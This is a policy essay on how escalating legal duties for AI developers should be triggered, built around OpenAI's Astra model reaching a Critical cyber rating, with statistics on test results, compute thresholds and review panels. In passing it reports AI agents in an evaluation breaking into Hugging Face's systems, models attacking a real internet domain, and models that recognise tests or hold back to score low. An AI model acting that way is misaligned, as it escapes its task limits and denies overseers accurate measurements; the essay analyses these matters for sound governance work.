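# Automatic and discretionary triggers for escalating AI obligations

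## What triggers an escalating obligation

An escalating obligation is a duty on an AI developer, or on a state, that becomes stricter in steps as evidence of danger grows. A developer might first have to report its test results, then admit outside auditors, and finally stop training a model. The stricter duties begin at a warning threshold, a level of capability, risk or computing power somewhat below the line that nobody may cross. The trigger is the event or decision that makes the stricter duty legally binding. Under some proposals a measured result is enough, while others require a decision by a regulator, an expert panel or an international body. Under mixed designs, the duty becomes stricter unless someone shows that the case does not warrant it.

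In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, Astra, on tasks that involve breaking into computer systems. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also counts if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet a new set of security controls.

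OpenAI decided internally that the stricter duty applied, and no regulator took part. Its staff and experts read the test results, but a score alone could not have triggered the duty because the definition of Critical doesn't include one. In such cases, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

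### From a test to a binding duty

The trigger in this case has five steps: measurement, the finding that the model meets the threshold, the start of the duty, challenge, and release. A rule-maker can decide separately for each step whether to make it mechanical or leave it to someone's judgment.

Measuring capability takes more judgment than measuring training compute, which is nearly mechanical because a developer can count the floating-point operations (FLOP) that went into a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI did not fully trust the score and built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Experts also led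 trials against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and in both Astra chained previously unknown flaws into a working attack. Somebody had to choose the flaws, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the model's safeguards stayed on, and each choice can change the result. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release.

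If a rule names a score, anyone can tell whether a model has met it by comparing two numbers. OpenAI instead had to judge its evidence against words such as "many" and "hardened", which leave room for disagreement. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's paper, reports success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15%, 17% and zero on the same levels. The improvement is large, but a reader could call the threshold met by stressing the Hard results or deny it by stressing the Elite ones. OpenAI, which also had evidence from its own expert-led trials, concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

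The duty can begin when the finding is made, on a fixed date afterward, or only when an order is issued. In the Astra case, it is hard to tell from OpenAI's published account on which day the duty to halt began, or whether it ever did. OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it made its finding because of what it could not rule out, which is more cautious than waiting for proof. But its action was narrower than the words "halt further development" suggest, since activities that met the new controls could continue. The company did stop some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but it attributes that pause to a separate incident in which AI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

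A developer may contest a finding that its model is dangerous, and an outsider may contest a finding that it is safe. A mechanical process for resolving the dispute would let a second laboratory repeat the test and treat its score as final, while a discretionary one would have a panel hear evidence and argument. In OpenAI's framework, the leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside measurements have no such standing. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers tests of the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs with its safeguards off.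 That result does not trigger any obligation by itself.

An escalating obligation can end automatically, through an expiry date or a repeat test, or it can end when someone is satisfied that a condition has been met. OpenAI's condition for releasing a Critical model is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It announced that Astra's safeguards met this condition in the same document in which it found that the model had reached the Critical threshold. In tests that try to trick a model into forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's condition doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number, so deciding whether such results are good enough still requires judgment. The condition for lifting the halt is even looser. OpenAI must stop only until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so on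 a literal reading, a developer with those specifications ready on the day of the finding would not have to halt anything.

All five steps also assume that the rule does not change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August, between the first announcement and the finding, that OpenAI was revising the framework itself. A developer that writes its own trigger can usually rewrite it too, so the commitment is weak if the trigger is easy to amend.

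### Four designs between automatic and discretionary

Any step can involve judgment, so triggers range from automatic to discretionary. Four designs illustrate this range. All the examples except the European one are invented.

| Design | How the stricter duty starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | A specified result starts it, and nobody decides whether to escalate | A model that breaks into a named test network in half of its runs goes to outside audit the next day |
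| Presumptive | A specified result starts it unless the developer, or a set majority of a body, shows or votes otherwise | The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the stricter class, and the developer may argue that it does not |
| Bounded discretion | An authority decides, but under fixed criteria, a deadline or a duty to give reasons | After such a break-in a regulator has 30 days to order an audit or publish its reasons for refusing |
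| Free discretion | An authority decides if and when it sees fit | A minister may order an audit of any model that seems dangerous |

A quick way to classify a real rule is by its default outcome, meaning what happens if the people with the power to decide do nothing. The audit goes ahead under the automatic and presumptive designs but not under bounded or free discretion, although under bounded discretion the regulator has then missed a deadline and has to answer for it. The largest change in the table is therefore between the presumptive design and bounded discretion, where the need to act shifts from whoever wants to avoid the duty to whoever wants to impose it.

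A rule can also look more automatic than it is. In the invented example of a fully automatic trigger, nobody decides whether to escalate, but somebody picked the test network, and somebody decides how long the model may spend on each run. When a legislator removes discretion over when the duty starts, that discretion often moves into the measurement, where fewer people are watching. OpenAI's framework resembles bounded discretion because it sets out a threshold and a duty in writing beforehand, but it has no decision-maker other than the developer.

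### Rules and standards

Legal scholars describe part of this problem with an older distinction between rules and standards. A rule's content is fixed in advance by the lawmaker, as with a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a court or an official to decide what it requires when judging what someone did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between them as a matter of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to guess the answer and the adjudicator has to work it out in each case.

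Rules cost less than standards overall when cases are frequent and alike. Suppose a rule costs F more to write than a standard but saves c each time someone applies it. Over n cases, the rule saves money if n × c is greater than F. If the extra drafting costs $1 million and each application saves $20,000, the rule breaks even at 50 cases. This calculation assumes that one rule fits every case. If cases differ, the drafters must either study every type in advance, which raises F, or accept a rule that catches some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct, which adds the cost of those errors.

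Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from how simple or complex a law is. A compute threshold is a rule with one number, but a formula that weighs thirty test scores would also be a rule if the lawmaker wrote it down in advance. Rules and standards also don't correspond exactly to automatic and discretionary triggers. A speed limit is a rule, but a police officer may still let a speeding driver go. Lawyers call this forbearance, which means that an authority chooses not to act even though its criteria for action are met.

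Under Kaplow's analysis, rules are poorly suited to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, because few companies build such models and each new model tends to differ from the last in the respects that matter. If OpenAI had written "90% on ExploitBench" into its framework, Astra would have crossed that threshold, but a perfect score had already been recorded, so the benchmark could no longer show how much more capable a successor was. A legislator would have to redraft the rule every year or two and incur F each time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to prepare to replace the metric itself as well as update the number.

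Rules also have advantages. OpenAI says in its framework that it now releases models more often than ever and needs evaluations that can keep up, so the number of cases is growing, even if they are not becoming more alike. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. This matters a great deal where safeguards take months to build, because a developer that learns what a standard required only after training has learned it too late. It is probably sensible to write the consequences as rules, since a legislator can say in advance what an audit involves and how soon it must begin, and to leave more of the threshold to judgment. OpenAI's framework roughly follows that division.

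### If-then commitments and tripwires

Developers' own policies are mostly if-then commitments. In the pattern Karnofsky (2024) describes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, if a model has capability X (the tripwire), then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. Karnofsky dates the first major discussion of the idea to late 2023. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would produce something similar. If-then commitments are appealing because they let a company prepare expensive safeguards ahead of time without slowing work on models that do not need them. The practice has since spread, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these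 measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

Most tripwires are standards in Kaplow's sense. Karnofsky quotes company phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" and explains that their vagueness did little harm at first, because a model that fails even easy questions about biological weapons is far from the tripwire on almost any interpretation. Once models pass the easy tests, whether they have reached the tripwire depends on how it is interpreted. Karnofsky therefore proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within a year or so. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Developers could then design cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires, and a model that fails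 those would very likely fail the limit eval too. Passing the limit eval would not prove that a model is dangerous in the real world, but no harder test would be practical, so Karnofsky suggests that people should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act on it. In legal terms, this is close to a presumptive trigger, though the test is slow and expensive to run.

Experts agree more about what a threshold should look like than about what should follow when a model crosses it. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to +2. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average, 1.56, and the statement that thresholds should be enforceable averaged 1.46. The statement that AI companies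 alone should set thresholds had the lowest average, −1.43. The questionnaire never asked whether thresholds are a good instrument, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, so these averages may overstate support for thresholds. On whether thresholds should be numerical, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest such share for any statement. The proposal that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses, which is the duty OpenAI attached to its Critical level, was the second most divisive statement.

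## Automatic triggers: turning a test result into a duty

A threshold such as "50% success" can trigger a duty automatically only if the rule also specifies how testers measure success. Suppose a legislator wants to require outside audits once a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and chooses to test this on a cyber range, a simulated network that testers let the model attack. The legislator would have to settle at least seven points in advance, and the right-hand column gives an invented example for each.

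| What the rule must fix | Wording in an invented rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The share of runs in which the model gains administrator control of the research department's systems |
| Test and version | Range R, version 2, starting outside the network with no login details |
| Who runs it | A government laboratory, using the model the developer plans to release, with its safeguards off |
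| Testing effort | Up to 100 million tokens a run, standard hacking tools, no internet access |
| Number of runs | Ten, all of which count; testers repeat any run that a technical fault interrupts |
| Statistical rule | The duty starts if the observed success rate is at least 50% |
| Start date | The audit begins 14 days after the tenth run |

If the rule leaves one of these points open, whoever runs the test decides it. Testing effort probably matters most. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, it allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run used 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in all 12 of its runs. A cap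 of 70 million would have cut off at least half of those runs, so the model would have scored 50% or less instead of 100% unless it had used fewer tokens under the cap.

The quantity used in a trigger needs to be chosen with similar care. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% in its CyScenarioBench test suite and solved 20 of the 22 challenges in another suite at least once. The "at least once" measure is generous because the score rises with the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each try has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries.

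The name of a test can be ambiguous. Fortune (2026) used "ExploitBench" for OpenAI's own follow-up set of 20 flaws, while Gooding used it for the public benchmark in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A law that named ExploitBench without specifying a version would invite a dispute over which one it meant. Test conditions also vary. The AI Security Institute gave models internet access in one exercise with seven models and 122 runs, because a capable human attacker would have it, but did not give them access on Zero Energy.

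### Six successes in ten runs

Suppose that all seven points are settled and a model succeeds in 6 of its 10 runs. The observed rate is 60%, but ten runs are a small sample, and the model's underlying success rate could be well above or below that. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. For an observed rate p over n runs, one standard version, the Wilson interval, runs between

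(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the interval runs from 31% to 83%. The 50% threshold lies well inside it, so the result is consistent with a true success rate clearly above or clearly below the threshold. A rule-maker can compare the threshold with the observed rate (the point estimate), the bottom of the interval or the top, and the choice changes how many successes are needed to trigger the duty.

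| The duty starts if this is at least 50% | Successes needed in 10 runs | Result of 3 in 10 | Result of 6 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 2 | Duty starts | Duty starts |
| Point estimate | 5 | No duty | Duty starts |
| Lower bound | 9 | No duty | No duty |

Both results in the table are real. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for an earlier version. Under a point-estimate rule, only the newer version would have gone to audit. But if both versions were equally capable, with a success rate near 50%, chance alone would still produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

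The lower-bound rule is lenient towards developers. A model with an underlying success rate of 80% would fail to reach nine successes in 62% of ten-run tests. The upper-bound rule is strict, and a model with an underlying rate of only 20% would trigger it in 62% of tests. The point estimate falls between them, but it would still miss a model with an underlying rate of 60% about one time in six. The best rule depends on whether a false alarm or a missed alarm does more harm, which no formula for the interval can determine.

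More runs would reduce the problem. At an observed rate of 60%, the lower bound rises above 50% at about 100 runs. Zorz reports a median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, so 100 runs would cost about $17,000 in model usage, which is little to a frontier developer. Small samples are therefore hard to justify in a binding rule, at least once the range has been built.

The rule must also stop anyone from choosing among batches of runs. If a developer whose model succeeds 60% of the time could discard any batch that reached the threshold and test again, it would have roughly a 60% chance of getting at least one result below the threshold in five tries. Interrupted runs leave a smaller loophole. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in 11 of 12 runs and that an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. Counting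 that run as a failure would have made no difference. But a model with four successes, four failures and two interrupted runs would score 40% if the rule counted the interruptions as failures and 50% if it excluded them.

### Compute, capability scores and incidents

Training compute avoids most of these statistical difficulties. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts and an outsider can verify it afterwards. A capability score isn't available until there is a model to test. The earlier warning is valuable if the duty is to build safeguards that take months to develop.

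A rule based on compute still has to specify which computing counts. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating training data. The larger weakness is that compute is only loosely related to danger. More compute improves a model's general accuracy fairly smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early versions could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the compute figure, and the same may be true of a dangerous ability.

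Capability scores are closer than compute to the harm that a rule is meant to prevent. The ideal input would be the risk itself, as in aviation, where regulators set acceptable probabilities of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, explains that AI lacks the historical data and well-understood failure modes that make this possible in aviation. Capability thresholds are a compromise between compute and risk, and the Forum found them the most common type in developers' frameworks. It also listed as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. That gap is serious for an automatic trigger, because only that determination starts the duty.

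Incidents are more direct evidence than any benchmark score, because nobody has to argue about whether a test resembles the real world. On 29 July 2026, as CyberScoop reported, a misconfigured evaluation by Irregular gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet, where they exploited a real domain as if it were part of the exercise. But an incident trigger works only after something has gone wrong, which is too late for the worst harms. Escalating obligations based on the number of incidents could also punish good monitoring, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find and report more incidents than a careless one.

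Because the inputs have different faults, some proposals use them in sequence. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece, argues that compute should determine which models developers must test, and that only the test results should determine restrictions. Without the compute threshold, start-ups would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that almost certainly don't pose the danger being tested for. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, likewise recommend pairing compute with capability thresholds. I would add incidents to catch what the tests miss, since a real break-in should prompt a new decision about restrictions whatever the model scored.

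### Size-based triggers in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have enacted only the compute part of that sequence, and they combine it with revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the law reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue of $500 million or more. New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar compute threshold, but it also set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost minimum and the distilled-model provision with California's wording.

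Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the law closely follows the other two states' thresholds but adds independent audits. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

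These triggers are automatic, so the duties apply without anyone first having to find that a model is dangerous. They also escalate on an odd basis, because a developer that has already trained a frontier model moves into the stricter class when its revenue passes $500 million, even if the model has not changed.

None of the three laws appears to tie a stricter duty to a measured dangerous capability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) plainly addresses what models can do, since it defines catastrophic risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people. But compute and revenue determine who carries the heavier duties. Developers address capability in the frameworks they write. SB 53 requires more transparency about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), which leaves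 the developer to choose the threshold.

Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford an audit, and using it spares small companies, but it indicates little about how dangerous a model is. In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation. The legislature would then have to vote again to impose a stricter duty, so the duty would not be automatic.

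### The case for automatic triggers

The most obvious advantage is speed. Constantin reported that AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days and ended on 13 November 2026, before the model's release. OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Under an automatic rule, a duty could have started on 14 November, before most people knew the model existed. A regulator who had to open a case, hear from the company and write a decision would have struggled to finish in four days.

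Developers can also plan around a fixed trigger. Arnold and Bernardo note that models often differ so much in compute that a developer will know well in advance whether it will cross the threshold. Planning is harder with capability scores, since a developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. Even so, engineers can measure a model against a published test and threshold during training, which they can't do if a panel decides later what it finds alarming.

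A third argument for automatic triggers is that the same score has the same consequence for every developer. An official with discretion might go easier on a national champion than on a foreign company, or harder on a developer that has recently embarrassed the government. But an automatic trigger treats developers equally only if their models are given the same tests. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it plans to test other companies' models. If a rule tied a duty to results on the range today, OpenAI would bear the duty because AISI tested its models first.

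Automatic triggers also spare officials blame for imposing a duty. An official who orders an audit faces an angry company and, if nothing goes wrong, can never prove that the audit was necessary. An official who lets the model through will probably hear no complaint unless there is a disaster. When the duty follows from a score, the official only has to record the score. This makes automatic triggers attractive for duties that burden the developer but are easy to reverse, such as an audit or a short delay. They are less attractive for a long halt, because a mistaken score would do a great deal of damage and nobody would be answerable for it.

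### How automatic triggers break

Tests become less useful over time. ExploitBench can't support a second, higher threshold now that Astra has a perfect score. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software engineering, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Harder tests don't necessarily last long. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it.

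One reply is to keep the test secret and replace it often. Secrecy stops developers from training on the answers, but it removes some of the predictability that made an automatic trigger appealing and makes results harder for outsiders to check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask for both protection against gaming and procedures that are transparent and reproducible wherever feasible. A workable compromise is to publish the type of task, the scoring method and some retired examples while keeping the live tasks hidden. The tester would still have to keep building new tests. If a range takes five months to build and is beaten in its first week of use, the tester needs several ranges under construction at once.

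Efficiency gains cause a similar problem for compute limits. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. The US government first used the 10^26 figure in October 2023. If the nine-month rate has held since then, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26 model from that time with about 5 × 10^24 operations, one-twentieth as many. Distillation is another way to stay under the limit, because the smaller model inherits much of the larger one's behaviour without needing the same training compute. New York's amended text no longer deals with distillation.

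The fixed limit is also covering more models. Maldonado reports that the first model passed 10^26 in February 2025 and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. So the limit may miss dangerous small models while covering a growing number of large ones that are no longer exceptional.

The usual answer is to update the limit on a schedule, but people disagree about what the limit is for. It should rise as the frontier moves if the aim is to pick out the few most advanced models, whose abilities nobody yet knows, but fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to catch every model above a given level of danger. The Transformer piece acknowledges this question and sets it aside. A legislator who requires "regular updates" without answering it leaves the main policy choice to whoever makes the updates.

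Arnold and Bernardo propose limiting that power by having the statute state the threshold's purpose, list the evidence that the updater must consider, and set the dates of reviews. They point out that the final draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. SB 53 improves on this with an annual reassessment, but a year may be too long. In internal evaluations in 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and it later found narrower gaps. A capability could therefore spread to freely available models between reviews.

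Developers may also adjust their training or testing to stay below a trigger. A company that wants to avoid an audit can stop training just under the compute limit, or train its model to refuse the tasks in the evaluation while leaving the underlying ability intact. It can also get a low result without lying, by giving its own testers weak tools and little time. This is the main reason to have outsiders run the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define the measures themselves rather than check those the company chose. They would also restrict moves between auditing and industry jobs and prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. But outside testers may have less access, and if they can't switch off a model's safeguards, they may measure the safeguards and miss the capability.

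Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Outside testers help less here, because the problem is the model's behaviour rather than the developer's incentives. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary use and compare the results with records of what the model does after release. But a low score will remain weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that fails to break into a network may still be able to do it. It may have lacked the time or the right prompt, or it may have held back. I therefore think an automatic trigger is safer for starting a duty than for ending one. A high score can reasonably trigger an audit without further discussion, but a low score on a repeat test shouldn't by itself release a developer from one.

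### A test with a setup error

Zero Energy, which both Astra models solved in every completed run, shows how a mechanical rule would handle a flawed test. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research department's main administrator account. AISI meant the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but a router configuration error let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected systems without doing so. Thesis9 describes the models as in effect starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker were already inside.

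With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% interval starts at about 76%, so the duty would begin under any of the three statistical rules. But the router was faulty, which leaves doubt about what the runs measured. More runs on the same router would not have reduced that doubt, because it does not come from sampling error.

There are good reasons to count the result anyway. Real attackers often do get a foothold first, for instance with a stolen password. The models still had to find their own way through a network with no planted weakness, and they built tools and devised techniques to do it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range, which suggests that the extra access was far from enough on its own. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the Astra models can do,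 and thinks they support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both.

However, nobody knows how often the models would have got in from outside. The range also had other weaknesses. Zorz notes that AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and that no security team was watching for intruders. Unlike the router error, these were limits AISI had chosen or accepted, and a rule could have listed them in advance.

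Under the invented rule at the start of this section, the result would not count, because the rule requires a start from outside the network. If the rule had specified only the range and the success rate, the result would count. Neither outcome is satisfactory, because the first lets a tester's mistake delay an audit of a model that is very probably dangerous, and the second imposes a duty on a developer because of a test that nobody intended to run. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical on its own evidence, so whether the result counted made no difference here, but it would matter a great deal if the range were the only trigger.

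Setup errors are common enough, as the Irregular incident in July also showed, that a rule should provide for them. When a test has departed from its specification, the rule could start the duty provisionally and require a corrected test within, say, 30 days. The duty would lapse if the model then fell below the threshold. AISI already plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Rerunning GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times would take a few days and cost roughly $2,000 in model usage, though repairing the range might take longer. The tester, not the developer, should declare that a test has departed from its specification. Even then, somebody has to judge whether an error was serious enough to matter, and the drafters can't list every error beforehand.

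## False alarms, missed alarms and the value of a review

A reviewer with the power to set aside doubtful test results will prevent some false alarms, in which a harmless model triggers stricter obligations. The reviewer will also make mistakes and let some dangerous models through. Whether the power is worth having depends on how serious each kind of error is, how accurate the test is and how often the reviewer is wrong.

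Let C be the cost of escalating against a model that turns out to be harmless, including audit fees, delay and whatever users lose by waiting. Let L be the extra loss from failing to escalate against a dangerous one. If the model has a probability p of being dangerous, escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, since the effort is wasted only when the model is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Escalating is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

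p > C / (C + L).

If both errors cause the same loss, the cutoff is 50%. If a missed alarm causes 20 times as much loss as a false one, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%. L should include only the loss the duty would prevent, so L is halved for an audit that would avert half the harm.

The cutoff also differs between duties. Suppose an audit and a halt would each prevent a loss of 100 units, but a needless audit would cause a loss of 1 unit and a needless halt a loss of 60. The cutoff is then about 1% for the audit and 37.5% for the halt. A model with a 20% chance of being dangerous should therefore be audited while its training continues, which would be impossible under a rule that triggered both duties at the same score.

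### Two flags in three are false

As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 models are tested and 5% of them are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32%, are dangerous. The test classifies 90% of each group correctly, but harmless models so outnumber dangerous ones that most flags are false. If L is 20 times C, it is still right to escalate against every flagged model, since 32% is far above the 4.8% cutoff. The trigger can therefore be in the right place even if most of the audited companies had done nothing dangerous.

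With these numbers, the test is useful mainly because it clears models. Before testing, each model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, which is just over the cutoff. A regulator with no test should therefore escalate against all 1,000, at a cost of 950C. Following the test costs 195C, made up of 95C for false alarms and 100C for the five dangerous models it misses.

### How good a panel has to be

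Now add a panel that hears the developer's case before the duty starts. Suppose it clears 80% of the false alarms, or 76 models, which saves 76C. It also wrongly clears a share q of the 45 true alarms, and each of those costs 20C, for a total of 900qC. Averaged over the 1,000 models tested, the panel helps only if

0.076C > 0.9qC,

so q must stay below about 8.4%. The panel can afford to release three of the 45 dangerous models but not four.

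This inequality states the choice between an automatic and a discretionary trigger. An automatic trigger has no panel, so the duty applies to all 140 flagged models. Discretion is better only if the false alarms it removes cost more than the missed alarms it adds. A panel can therefore be right more often than the test and still make matters worse. If it wrongly cleared 10% of the true alarms, it would decide 83% of its cases correctly, whereas automatic escalation is right about only 32% of flagged models. But it would save 76C by removing false alarms and lose 90C by missing true ones.

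A panel may clear a true alarm because the evidence is thin, the developer argues well or the panel is under pressure. A slow panel can do similar damage. Suppose the duty starts only after the panel decides, and a tenth of the loss occurs in the meantime. Even if the panel never cleared a dangerous model, the delay would cause losses of 90C, which is more than the panel saves. The usual remedy is to start the duty at once and let the panel lift it, as a presumptive trigger does. The harmless developers then bear part of C while they wait for the decision.

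A panel that sees only flagged models also can't catch the five dangerous models that the test missed. Those five do slightly more harm in total than all 95 false alarms, so a power to escalate against unflagged models could be worth as much as a power to clear flagged ones. It would be harder to use well, because the panel would have to find five dangerous models among 860 unflagged ones.

### When the answer flips

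More generally, if a panel clears a share r of the false alarms, it helps when

q < r × (false alarms / true alarms) × (C / L).

The table gives the highest tolerable q for different stakes and different tests, with everything else as before.

| | Test wrongly flags 2% of harmless models | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 5C | 6.8% | 33.8% | No limit |
| L = 20C | 1.7% | 8.4% | 25.3% |
| L = 100C | 0.3% | 1.7% | 5.1% |

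A panel that wrongly clears 5% of true alarms is worth having in six of the nine cells, though only barely in the bottom right. In the cell marked "No limit", only 14% of flagged models are dangerous, which is below the 17% cutoff, so a flag alone shouldn't start the duty. Any panel that clears 80% of the false alarms is an improvement there. Reviews are most useful when the test is poor and the stakes are moderate. As the test improves or the stakes rise, a panel has to be almost infallible to be worth having.

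The tolerable q also depends on the share of models that are dangerous. If that share rose from 5% to 20%, with L at 20C and the original test, the tolerable q would fall from 8.4% to 1.8%. A panel that is helpful today could therefore be harmful in a few years, even if its judgment got no worse, because more of the models reaching it were dangerous.

When the stakes are very high, the test result no longer affects the regulator's decision. An unflagged model in the example still has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, which exceeds the cutoff once L is more than 171 times C. The regulator should then impose the duty on every model that comes up for testing. If a compute threshold decides which models are tested, that threshold alone would determine which models face the duty.

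### Confirmation by a second test

A rule-maker who distrusts panels might require a second test instead. If the second test is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, it will again flag about 40 of the 45 dangerous models but only nine or ten of the 95 harmless ones. A model flagged by both tests has an 81% chance of being dangerous, up from 32% with one test.

Requiring both flags before any duty starts would still be a slight mistake at L = 20C, because the second test would avoid 85.5C in false alarms but add 90C in losses by clearing dangerous models. Using the tests at different steps makes more sense. With the cutoffs in the earlier example, the first flag justifies an audit and the second justifies a halt.

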